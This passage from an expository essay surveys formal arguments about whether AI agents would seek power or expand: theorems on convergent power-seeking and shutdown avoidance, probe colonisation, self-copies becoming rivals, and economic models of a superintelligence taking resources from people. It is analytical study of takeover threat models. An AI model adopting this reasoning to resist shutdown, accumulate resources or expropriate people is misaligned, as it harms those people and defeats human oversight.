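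- *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one,
- *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher one,
- *absolutely* convergent if it chooses the higher one with probability 1.

These must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Tarsney tests several definitions of power against them. Under the simplest, *inclusion*, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. *Interiority* requires the larger set of lotteries to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. *Permuted inclusion* and *permuted interiority* make the same comparisons but allow the outcomes to be relabelled first.

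| Definition of more power | Strength of convergence | Tarsney's result |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Strict | Proposition 1 |
| Interiority | Absolute | Proposition 2 |
| Permuted inclusion | Weak only | Proposition 3 |
| Permuted interiority | Strict | Proposition 4 |

The choice between two outcomes and eight is a case of inclusion, because the eight contain the two. If expansion has no downside, the AI gains by taking the valley under 75% of goals and gains nothing under the other 25%. If it tosses a coin when it gains nothing, it takes the valley under 87.5% of goals in total. This fits Proposition 1. Convergence is not absolute here because the AI doesn't expand under the remaining 12.5%.

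To illustrate interiority, suppose an agent can raise any one of three outcomes to a probability of 60%, leaving the other two at 20% each. With more resources, it could raise one to 80%, leaving the others at 10% each. If its utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, its expected utility rises from 0.7 to 0.85. Any agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes gains, because it can move probability from what it likes less to what it likes more. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may increase power in this sense, but acknowledges quite a bit of idealisation.

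Permuted inclusion fails to produce strict convergence because an extra option may never be any agent's favourite. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Outcome 3 always has the same probability, so the decision depends only on whether the agent prefers outcome 1 or outcome 2. An agent that prefers outcome 1 goes up, and one that prefers outcome 2 goes down. These preferences are equally likely, so the agent is as likely to go up as down, even though going down offers more lotteries.

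### When the best outcome is already certain

Proposition 2 is the strongest result, but its conditions exclude the case that matters most for an agent that has enough. It requires one set of lotteries to lie strictly inside another, which is possible only if every lottery in the smaller set gives every outcome a nonzero probability. The proposition therefore applies only to an agent that cannot guarantee or rule out any outcome before it expands.

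An agent that can already secure its best outcome does not meet this condition. If the AI wanted to destroy the archive, it could burn the records today and would gain nothing from a second data hall. The AI that wants to keep the archive readable gains from the hall because it can't yet be sure of success.

A defender can use the argument from doubt, that no real agent is completely certain. Then the condition may hold after all, but the gain may be as small as the doubt. Proposition 2 implies that the agent will accept some risk to gain power if the risk is small enough, but it gives no general figure for how small.

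### Powers that cannot be ranked

Most real choices open some options and close others. Tarsney proved that no ranking of all possible positions can be even weakly convergent while its strict preferences are strictly convergent. The proof uses two kinds of power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one and get an even chance of the other nine, or raise the probability of one to 3/12 and leave the other nine at 1/12 each.

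An agent that is easy to please assigns a utility of 1 to nine outcomes and 0 to the tenth. It rules out the bad outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1, because raising the probability of a favourite would give it only 11/12. An agent that is hard to please assigns a utility of 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest. It raises the probability of its favourite, which gives it an expected utility of 1/4, because ruling out a bad outcome would give it only 1/9. Tarsney's three conditions do not determine which kind of agent is more common, since that depends on the distribution from which the utilities are drawn.

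Similarly, taking the valley might give the AI new outcomes but increase the chance of an accident that it now avoids. An AI that finds nearly every outcome acceptable would stay where it is, while one whose favourite outcome is rare might take the valley. We would have to know something about the AI's goals to predict which it would do.

Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can be in a better position than that, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Most agents would want such power unless their prospects were already very good or getting it required great sacrifices. Tarsney contrasts this with a crowded world like ours, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for absolute power, and seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

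Having no rivals has two opposite effects here. It removes the opponents who would stop an AI from gaining nearly absolute power, but it may also mean that the AI's prospects are already very good. An agent can also have power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from others. For example, if several friends order a pizza and each would accept whatever any other suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings.

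### Three biases, none of them towards resources

Gallow also begins with random desires, but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow draws the desires of an agent called Sia so that every possible world is equally likely to please it, and its desires about each world are independent of its desires about the others. A world includes what Sia does, so Sia might like getting an outcome by staying at home but dislike getting the same outcome by expanding.

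With desires like these, Sia is as likely to prefer any act to another as the reverse. If the only acts are taking the valley and leaving it, and there are no later choices, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow finds three biases when there are more options or later choices.

One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. An uncertain act's expected utility averages over many possible worlds, good and bad, so the act is seldom the best or worst available. If desires are drawn from a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. That square root is 1 for a certain result and 0.5 for four equally likely results. Gallow sees no reason why acquiring resources should leave less to chance, and new technology may well leave more.

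Sia is also biased towards keeping its desires. If it keeps them, it can later choose between a and b, while if it changes them, it will certainly choose a. The better of two random worlds beats a third with probability 2/3, so that is the probability that Sia keeps its desires.

The remaining bias, towards acts that allow more choices later, looks most like a reason to expand. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for 26 days, and can either take that day's prize and end the game or wait for the next one. It takes the first prize only if it prefers that prize to all 25 others, so it waits on the first day with probability 25/26. But Gallow warns that having more possible choices is not the same as having more safety or resources. In a game of Russian roulette where surviving a round always leads to another choice between playing and stopping, and declining ends the game, the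 same bias favours playing.

Gallow's other doubts are about the downsides of expansion for Sia. Becoming a billionaire would help Gallow with many things, but Gallow doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. A superintelligence that wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to hoard resources first. The claim that a superintelligence could acquire resources with little downside assumes something about what it wants, because a downside is something an agent does not want.

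### Counting plans instead of comparing two

A commenter on an earlier draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* gave the strongest reply. The commenter accepted that, of any two complete plans, each is equally likely to be the better one, but thought this answered the wrong question. In the commenter's view, predicting whether Sia will begin by gaining technology or resources requires comparing *all* the plans that begin that way with all those that don't.

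The choice between two outcomes and eight shows how both claims can be true. Gallow's version has ten plans, because an outcome reached at home counts separately from the same outcome reached after expanding. Two plans involve staying at home and eight involve taking the valley. Given one plan of each kind, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. But there is an 80% chance that Sia's favorite of the ten involves taking the valley.

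Gallow granted that having more plans favours the step that leads to them, but replied that such plans may also leave more to chance. Gallow had no idea which bias would be stronger in the commenter's example. Either can be stronger in a simple case where Sia's desires are drawn from a normal distribution and the two plans that stay at home have certain results. If each of the eight other plans has four equally likely results, the best plan takes the valley about 57% of the time instead of 80%. If each has eight equally likely results, it does so about 48% of the time.

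Other commenters on the draft objected that real desires are not independent, because an agent usually values similar worlds similarly. This objection could support either side. If every easily reached outcome resembles the present, an agent that wants something very different needs more powerful means. But if the six outcomes in the valley are nearly the same as the two at home, the agent gains almost nothing by taking the valley. Gallow asked critics which distribution they would use instead. One commenter thought that the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one that AI training actually produces, and that nobody has shown it to be dangerous.

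### Useful, likely and catastrophic

Thorstad accepts much of the mathematics and objects to the conclusions people draw from it. Bostrom's definition, Thorstad argues, runs together two claims, and forecasts of catastrophe need a third:

- *Goal realization*: certain things, such as resources, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
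- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad illustrates the gaps between these claims by comparing drawing a salary, robbing a bank and seeking control of the world. He thinks the results of Turner and colleagues are mainly relevant to shutdown. An AI that was already trying to disempower people would probably resist being switched off, but its resistance would not explain why it was trying to disempower them.

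On the gap between useful and likely, Tarsney argues that an agent might dislike seeking power, but if we know nothing about its goals, it might just as well enjoy it. Such preferences would then make the prediction less certain without reversing it. On the gap between likely and catastrophic, Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. This is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the chance is 50%. Tarsney leaves open how many agents would seek power when they would probably fail and failure would leave them worse off.

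### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects that the threat may be too easy to remove. The single shutdown state could be replaced with *Dreamland*, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move from any state to any other, but it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside. The theorem of Turner and colleagues then implies that most reward functions favour going in. With 100 states in Dreamland and eight outcomes outside, a patient agent with randomly drawn rewards would go in about 93% of the time.

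If this is right, designers could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see that all the sheep are much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents do, including whether they would avoid shutdown, which looks unattractive in the theorems because it is only one state.

The best defence is to accept the second option and count only differences that goals are likely to be about. People build AI systems to affect the world outside, where many tasks depend on whether an archive is readable or burnt, but hardly any depend on whether an AI has reached its fortieth sheep or its forty-first. This preserves the intuition that most useful goals favour staying switched on. But it relies on knowing what goals AI systems are likely to have, so the argument no longer works for an agent whose goals are completely unknown. The same question arises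 about the valley, because the six new outcomes may matter as little as six more sheep to an AI that has enough for its task.

### Could the agent easily have had other goals?

Thorstad also doubts that permutations are relevant, because an agent acts on its own values, not on rearranged versions of them. The permutations matter only if the agent could easily have had those other values, for example after slightly different training. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes a possible person, but not one Thorstad might easily have become. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more permutations that favour crime, without making crime any more likely.

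In the archive example, developers who trained an AI to keep records readable would be unlikely to get one that valued burning them equally highly. The AI might more plausibly learn to value something close to the task, such as passing inspections. Whether that goal would give it a reason to take the valley depends on what the inspectors check, so counting permutations cannot determine the answer.

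Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They say that, under their conditions, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power only if one has no other information. In practice one has some, since designers usually try to specify good rewards. They reply that it may still be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. On this view, the permutations show how many reward functions designers have to avoid. How often designers fail to avoid them depends on training, and Thorstad's earlier working paper, like the later one, treats the theorems as insufficient to settle that question.

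### What remains for an agent without rivals

None of these theorems assumes a rival or an evolutionary history, so, like the Bit Universe, they show that a lone agent can have a reason to expand. They also show that, for many ways of drawing goals at random, more goals give the agent a reason to prefer extra options than give it a reason to prefer fewer.

The theorems set no lower limit on how much a lone agent would gain, so they don't predict how far it would expand. Suppose it can repeatedly quadruple the number of outcomes within its reach. The table shows how much each quadrupling raises the utility of its best outcome, averaged over random goals. In the middle column, utilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the last column, they are drawn from an exponential distribution with an average of 1, which has no maximum but makes high values increasingly rare.

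| Outcomes before and after | Average gain, utilities between 0 and 1 | Average gain, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2, then 8 | 0.22 | 1.22 |
| 8, then 32 | 0.08 | 1.34 |
| 32, then 128 | 0.02 | 1.37 |

If each step subtracts 0.05 from the agent's gain, the average gain in the middle column is enough to justify the first two steps but not the third. In the last column, every further step is worth taking on average, no matter how many came before. Both distributions treat all outcomes alike, and in both, each step is strictly better under 75% of goals if nothing is subtracted. The theorems therefore apply equally to an agent that would soon stop and to one that would continue as long as new outcomes remained.

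## When expansion costs more than it returns

Even a small penalty for expanding kept many agents with randomly drawn goals where they were. Those examples treated the penalty as a single number. In practice, an agent that expands usually has to give something up now and wait for the benefit, so its patience matters too.

Suppose a lone agent gives up C units of utility once in order to expand. After T years it starts to gain g units, and it goes on gaining g every year for ever. With a yearly discount rate of r, a benefit t years away counts e^(−rt) times as much as one today. The expansion is worthwhile if

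C < g × e^(−rT) / (1 − e^(−r))

The right-hand side is the *present value* of the gains, meaning what all of them together are worth on the day the agent decides.

If expansion costs 10 and returns 1 a year starting after 100 years, then at a discount rate of 1% the gains are worth about 37, and the agent expands. At 5% they are worth about 0.14, and it does not. It breaks even at about 1.75%. The table shows the longest wait the same agent would accept at different rates.

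| Yearly discount rate | Longest wait the agent accepts |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years |
| 1% | 231 years |
| 0.1% | 4,600 years |
| 0.0001% | 11.5 million years |

For an agent whose goal is already fully satisfied, g is 0 and expansion is not worth any resources. The risk of losing a new site lowers its value much as impatience does. If the site has a 5% chance of being destroyed each year, even a perfectly patient agent should value it roughly as an agent with a 5% discount rate would value a safe one.

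### How little energy a launch might take

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates the energy a civilization would need to send self-copying probes to every galaxy it could reach. The plan begins on Mercury. Machines cover one square kilometre of it with solar panels and use the power to mine metal, turn it into solar collectors and launch these into orbit around the Sun. The new collectors supply more power, so mining speeds up, and Mercury is used up after 31 years. The finished collectors turn a third of the Sun's light into usable power, and the launchers pass half of that on to the probes.

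Each probe carries a 30-gram *replicator*, a machine that can land on an asteroid and build whatever it needs, including copies of itself. Most probes also carry a rocket for braking. The expansion of the universe slows the others on their way to distant galaxies.

| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Number of probes | Time the swarm needs to power all launches |
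|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 231 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 165 billion | 24 minutes |

The arithmetic behind the six hours is sound. A 15-tonne probe at 80% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 9 × 10²⁰ joules, so 1.5 billion of them have about 1.4 × 10³⁰. The launchers deliver about 6.3 × 10²⁵ joules a second, so launching all the probes takes about six hours. (The paper prints ten times the correct kinetic energy for the 1-kilogram probe, but its total is right.) The six hours don't include building the swarm. Taking Mercury apart against its own gravity requires 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, more than all the launches, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the available power goes to this work. Even so,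 taking the planet apart would use less than two days of the finished swarm's output.

The assumptions are easier to doubt. Nobody has built a machine that can start an industry from bare rock, let alone one that weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg defend the idea by pointing to acorns, which weigh about a gram and can grow into oaks that make more acorns. They also calculate that with a 500-tonne replicator, based on a cautious design from 1980, the six hours would become 11,400 years.

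*Eternity in Six Hours* treats its assumptions about rockets and dust as the weakest. If the fission rocket were half as efficient, each probe would have to weigh about 9,600 tonnes instead of about 31, because it would need extra fuel to slow down the fuel it carries. Powering the launches would take nearly six days, which is still very little. Dust is a bigger threat. The fastest probes fold up to a frontal area of only one square centimetre, and 40 of them set out for each galaxy so that at least one should arrive. The number required grows exponentially with the density of the dust. With ten times as much dust, each of the farthest galaxies would require nearly a quadrillion probes.

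*Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), a speculative essay, makes less optimistic assumptions about the probes. Each tonne of payload needs 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding and other equipment, and 100 or 1,000 probes go to each galaxy at 90% of the speed of light. A trillion 50-tonne probes would have about 5.8 × 10³³ joules of kinetic energy. With Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiencies, launching them would take about three years of the swarm's output, or 0.1% of its output over three thousand years. Later generations would need no energy from the sender because, as *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) points out, they draw it from the places they reach.

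If these estimates are even roughly right, a lack of energy would rarely stop an agent that already controls most of the Sun's light from expanding. The estimates weaken one of Ćirković's reasons for expecting civilizations to stay compact, which is that interstellar expansion would keep requiring a lot of resources. An agent could still hold back because it was impatient, because expansion was risky, or because it already had enough resources.

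An agent's impatience would limit its expansion more than the energy its probes require. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a pair of fission probes would need five million years to reach it. Even if they then gave the agent the output of ten billion Suns, and it valued energy there as much as energy at home, it would not send them if it discounted the future by more than about one part in 80,000 a year. If the probes required a thousand times as much energy, that threshold would fall only to about one part in 90,000.

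But an agent's impatience does little to protect anyone nearby. Even at a discount rate of 5% a year, a benefit 31 years away keeps about a fifth of its value, so an agent that would ignore Andromeda because of its distance might well dismantle Mercury.

A patient agent without rivals also has little reason to hurry. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* estimates that cosmic expansion carries roughly one galaxy a year out of reach, out of at least a billion. Spending a thousand years testing probes would therefore lose at most about a millionth of them. An agent might even gain by saving energy for later. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković observe that the energy needed for a given computation falls with temperature, so a joule could do up to 10³⁰ times as much computing once the universe has cooled. This favors using energy late, but not necessarily collecting it late, since stars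 burn out in the meantime.

### Copies that become rivals

Armstrong and Sandberg list five reasons why a civilization might launch such probes. Some members might want to colonise, some to escape, and others to stop them. The civilization might also want to get ahead of others or insure itself against disaster. An agent with no rivals and no internal disagreements would have only the insurance motive, unless its goal required more resources. But once it had distant copies, they might start to disagree with each other.

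A copy near Alpha Centauri would take almost nine years to answer a question, and a copy in Andromeda would take five million. Neither could wait for instructions, and the original would learn of any change in their aims far too late to correct it. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) argues that errors can build up in any self-replicating system whose parts have limited accuracy. In *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022), a probe becomes a predator when a mutation stops it from recognising other variants as itself. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) simulated such predators across a network of stars and found that large numbers of ordinary probes can survive them. An AI that began expanding without competitors could therefore create its own, even if they didn't end the expansion.

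The danger grows with the number of copying steps. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of changing a copy's aims. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) mentions a scenario in which probes consume the Galaxy within 150 generations. After 150 steps, only about 22% of lines of descent would still have the original aims. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly directly to their targets, so at most two steps separate any colony from its origin, and about 98% would keep the original aims. But with four billion destinations, even a one-in-a-million chance of change in a single step would leave about 4,000 colonies with different aims.

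Some of those colonies might spread faster than others. Armstrong and Sandberg discuss an argument by the economist Robin Hanson that a species which hops from star to star will evolve culturally towards rapid expansion, with no concern for saving resources. A lone agent that spread in short hops could therefore create competitive pressure among its descendants that it never faced itself. Direct flights leave fewer generations for this evolution to happen.

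This possibility belongs in the calculation of cost. Let q be the chance that a new colony becomes a rival, and L the present value of the harm it would then do. If V is the present value of the gains from a loyal colony, the agent should expand only if

(1 − q) × V > C + qL

In the earlier example, V was about 37 and C was 10. If a rival would do harm worth 1,000, the agent should found the colony only if the chance of betrayal is below about 2.6%.

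L may be small if the colony is very far away, because cosmic expansion could prevent it from ever coming back. Separation also doesn't necessarily lead to war. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković (2018) called a similar prediction of endless conflict among humanity's descendants in space "largely flawed and unpersuasive".

An agent could reduce the danger by sending machines that cannot copy themselves. *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes* (2009) found that 256 such probes, each carrying 256 smaller ones, could explore on a timescale comparable to estimates for self-replicating probes. The agent could also limit copying. *Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan-Tipler debate* describes a proposal modelled on the Hayflick limit, the number of times an ordinary human cell can divide. These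 precautions suit an agent that wants information or a few backups, but they are much less useful to one that wants all the matter it can reach.

### Colonies that stop expanding

A colony whose aims change may lose interest in expansion. In *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe*, the physicist Claudius Gros (2005) objected to the assumption that colonies inherit their founders' dedication to expansion. In his model, expanding civilizations found colonies but sometimes stagnate, and stagnant ones may die out or start expanding again. Gros concluded that the Galaxy could contain a stable population of expanding civilizations without filling up, provided they stop expanding often enough.

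How often is enough depends on what happens to the stagnant ones. Let n be the rate at which expanding civilizations multiply, after subtracting those that die out. Let a be the rate at which they stop, b the rate at which stagnant civilizations resume, and d the rate at which stagnant civilizations die out. Gros's equations then imply that runaway growth ends only if

a > n × (1 + b/d)

Suppose expanding civilizations increase in number by 0.1% a year. If stagnant ones are as likely to resume expanding as to die out, the total number of civilizations shrinks only if expansion lasts less than 500 years on average. If they are ten times as likely to resume, expansion must last less than about 91 years. If they never die out but sometimes resume, the total grows however often expansion stops. Well-maintained machines might last almost indefinitely, so a pause in their expansion would be weaker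 evidence of a permanent end than a pause in ours.

Gros's point also lowers the return a lone agent can expect from founding colonies, because the agent cannot count on them to keep founding more or to send anything back.

### An AI with a control problem of its own

An AI might create a rival without leaving its own planet. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Gans asked whether a superintelligent AI that wanted only paperclips would build another AI to gather resources for it. He used a "jungle" economy model, in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has.

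Each person in the model has a strength s between 0 and 1 and holds f(s) units of resources. The AI starts with nothing and can reach strength y by spending c(y). It then takes what all weaker people hold, which leaves it with

∫ f(s) ds − c(y), with s running from 0 to y

If the AI always has a use for more, it takes everything when f(s) is greater than c′(s) at every level of strength, meaning that each further person has more to take than the extra strength costs. It must also be able to cover the cost of each step from what it has already taken. Suppose everyone holds the same amount, so that f(s) = 1. If c(y) = y²/4, then c′(y) is never more than 0.5, and the AI takes everything. If c(y) = y², then c′(y) reaches 1 at y = 0.5, and the AI stops after robbing the weaker half.

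Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with narrower goals, and that it can gain power only through an AI that specialises in gaining power. Such a specialist would be stronger than its maker and would want its maker's resources. The paperclip AI foresees that switching on this specialist would leave it with no paperclips, so it never does. It does switch on research specialists, because they gain no power over it. It gets further resources only through voluntary trade.

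Building a specialist whose goal is to hand over whatever it gathers might not solve the problem. Drawing on Bostrom's argument from doubt, Gans argues that the specialist would never be sure its work was finished, so it might keep gathering power with resources that its maker would rather turn into paperclips.

The AI's restraint in the model also depends on betrayal being certain. If betrayal were only likely, an AI that valued every paperclip equally might accept the risk for a large enough gain, whereas a nearly satisfied agent with bounded utility would refuse even a small risk. The argument is therefore least likely to hold for the maximiser that people fear most.

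The model also doesn't show that an AI would leave unclaimed land alone. The AI needs power to take resources from people, but simple mining machines might be enough in an empty valley. It would face the control problem there only if the work required a helper that could overpower the AI that made it.

### Copying a goal exactly

An agent that could copy its goals exactly and keep them fixed in every copy would avoid most of this problem. Gans accepts that an AI that kept its original goals as it learned would again take everything under the earlier conditions. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* argues that reliable copying removes the build-up of errors. Computers already copy stored data reliably. For example, if each of three records of a bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a majority vote among them fails about three times in a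 trillion.

Preserving a goal is harder when the copy is meant to be more capable than the original. In *Successor alignment*, elifland and niplav use the title phrase for the problem of how an AI can build a more capable successor that shares its aims. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, considers Gans's two assumptions highly debatable but reaches a similar conclusion without them. A trained AI may not pursue the goal its designers wrote down, and the goals it did learn are spread across billions of numbers that it may be unable to interpret. In Salib's example, an AI rewarded for making paperclips has learned to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster and learns to value casting instead. The successor makes more paperclips, but the first AI would consider the metal wasted because it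 values bending it.

This obstacle may be temporary. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, predicts that AI systems will eventually understand and edit their own workings, or design successors that can. With no competitors, an agent could wait until then. It may not even need a better successor, because it can expand by copying itself.

However, even a perfect copy can be a rival if its goal refers to itself. Salib points out that an AI that wants to maximise the metal *it* bends creates a competitor by copying itself, since each copy wants the metal for its own use. Salib expects such goals to be common because training usually rewards a system only for what it does itself. If the AI with the archive wants the records to stay readable, a copy on another continent will send its last spare part to whichever site needs it more. But the two will compete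 for that part if each wants the archive in its own care to pass inspection.

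## What competition among AI systems adds

With many rivals instead of two competing copies, AIs that expand can end up holding most sites, even if hardly any AI wants to expand. Suppose a thousand AIs each control one site in a region with plenty of unclaimed land. Of these, 990 want nothing beyond their own site. The other ten spend whatever they earn on new sites run by copies of themselves, increasing their holdings by 10% a year. After 50 years, those ten and their copies hold about 54% of all sites, and after a century more than 99%.

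The example requires only a few systems that copy themselves into new places, and enough time. No AI changed its goals during that century, and the example does not assume that resources are useful for most goals. Zador and LeCun's argument would no longer apply, because AIs that copied themselves freely would start to undergo natural selection.

### A race at the frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) applies this reasoning to an extreme case, in which colonies grow at "oases" such as stars and then launch seeds towards other oases. Hanson assumed that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever lands first keeps it. He also assumed that colonies have or develop different values, and that the process lasts long enough for selection to determine which colonies are at the front.

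Suppose a colony launches N seeds, and A seeds must set out for one to survive the journey. The colony can then expect N/A successors. If colonies at the front had more than one successor each, some lineage could launch a little earlier or fly a little farther. It would have fewer successors but would not die out, and it would pull ahead of the rest. The lineages that stay in front are therefore those that maximise

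x/T, subject to N/A ≥ 1

where x is the length of each journey and T is the time from one landing to the next. At the very front, N/A falls to 1, so on average only one of all the seeds a colony launches survives to found another.

For example, suppose every colony grows for 40 years and then launches 1,000 seeds at half the speed of light, and every ten light-years of travel destroys nine tenths of those remaining. A lineage that travels ten light-years at a time has 100 successors per colony and takes 60 years per step, so it advances at 17% of the speed of light. A lineage that travels 30 light-years at a time has one successor per colony and takes 100 years per step, so it advances at 30% of the speed of light. The second lineage reaches every distant oasis first, even though it loses 999 of every 1,000 seeds.

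A frontier colony reinvests everything until its growth slows to the rate at which delay reduces the value of a seed, then spends nearly all its capital on seeds at once. Hanson expected colonists who fell behind to keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry after the others, with little interest in building anything lasting.

Such a race can leave many resources unused. Hanson compared it to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched", because collecting most of a star's light may take too long for a colonist racing others. A lone agent that could use all the energy would not have this reason to leave starlight behind. Hanson conceded that slower waves of colonists might follow and use what the first wave left. But at any time, a second wave from the same origin, moving at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, would have covered less than half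 as much space.

Selection in this model acts on what colonists do, whatever their reasons. An AI that wanted an archive at every star could expand as fast as any other by putting off building the archives. It would fall behind only if its goal required it to spend resources along the way. But if the competition never ended, it might never build any archives. A single agent with the same goal and no competitors could build them as it expanded, much as Hamilton and May's single owner had no need to send out offspring that would die on the way.

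### Breeders and wild populations

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that existing competition among companies and armies will select for selfish AI. The argument rests on biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new systems from old ones, and users adopt some systems more than others. Hendrycks expects many advanced AIs rather than one, partly because armies, companies and private users need different things.

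Hendrycks calls a system "selfish" if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. For example, an AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so the company that uses it may do better. AIs that are harder to switch off will tend to last longer. Generals may accept a 10% chance of losing control of AI weapons if they are certain they would be defeated without them.

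Under this argument, competition would produce a different kind of agent from Bostrom's. Hendrycks thinks a paperclip maximiser would do badly among rivals that did not share its obsession. If AIs could edit their own values, the AIs that valued their own spread above everything else would displace the rest, a process Hendrycks calls *fitness convergence*. But a patient AI with another goal might keep up by behaving the same way, as Hanson's colonists show.

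The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion, because dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary and pass on their traits, and some leave more offspring than others. Yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient breeds by killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Present AI systems meet this test because people decide which ones to develop and release. Domestication doesn't make them safe, since some breeders want fighting dogs, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill.

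Hendrycks could answer that competition leaves the breeders no choice. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer in competitive industries. Passengers wanted safe flights, regulators set standards, and the legal settlements after the Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has many uses and its workings are opaque. The comparison is weaker still because airline passengers are choosing their own safety, whereas a company may profit from an AI that takes resources from other people. Competition would favour restraint in that case only if laws or customers made the company pay for the harm.

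Domestication also doesn't keep a population small. Boudry and Friederich note that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of mammalian biomass. Cattle spread across the world because people wanted more of them, so they didn't need to be selfish. Obedient AI systems could likewise come to use vast amounts of land and power, although that expansion would follow from what people wanted.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that unsupervised AIs that "go feral", copying themselves and competing for computing power and money over many generations, should be expected to become selfish and seek dominance. Even then, Boudry and Friederich suspect that very intelligent AIs would plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. This argument is persuasive for a single AI that controls all copying, but less so for many independent AIs. Hanson's colonists also plan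 ahead, but each colony can plan only for its own descendants, so selection still determines which colonies lead.

### When a strong AI takes less

Competition can also restrain an AI. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models a superintelligence that cares nothing for human welfare and wants zinc, which people produce, to make paperclips. As long as governments can punish theft and find it worthwhile, the AI buys the zinc it needs. Thompson then supposes that the AI has become too strong to punish.

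If other, equally strong AIs control neighbouring regions, people can move to them. The local AI can take everything once, which gives it S, but many people then leave, and it gets only s in each later period. Or it can take a moderate amount, T, in every period, and people stay. If a gain one period later counts δ times as much as one now, it takes the moderate amount when

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, this holds if δ is at least two thirds, so an AI at least that patient leaves people enough to make them stay.

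If people have nowhere to go, s is still low and the same inequality applies, because people who have lost everything have little incentive to produce more. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who asked in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) why many Chinese in the 1920s preferred the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who taxed them heavily year after year, to roving bandits who robbed them and left. A roving bandit takes everything, since whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A settled bandit who keeps the others out gains from what his subjects produce next year. Suppose they would produce 100 units a year without any tax, and one unit less for each percentage point of tax. He collects the most, 25 units a year, at a rate of 50%, and nothing at 100%.

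Rivalry therefore restrains a ruler when people can choose between rulers, but encourages plunder when several bandits prey on the same people. It can also make a ruler expect a shorter reign, and Olson argued that an autocrat who expects a brief reign does better to confiscate. In the zinc example, an AI with δ = 0.95 takes the moderate amount if its position is secure, but takes everything if it thinks a rival has more than about a 30% chance of displacing it each period.

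Even a secure ruler who taxes moderately may want more territory. Olson thought most of the harm autocrats do to society came from their appetites for "military power, international prestige, and larger domains". His model and Thompson's explain why a ruler would take less from each subject, but they do not predict that the ruler would stop expanding.

In Thompson's bleakest case, an AI has only one opportunity to steal. People respond by producing just enough to live on, so there is almost nothing to take. The AI can then ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they have yet to produce. If ignoring them is worth 5 to the AI and the zinc is worth 8 on delivery, the AI pays as long as it values a later gain at 5/8 or more of an immediate one. But the game ends when people deliver the zinc, so the AI can never take its payment back.

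### How useful people would have to be

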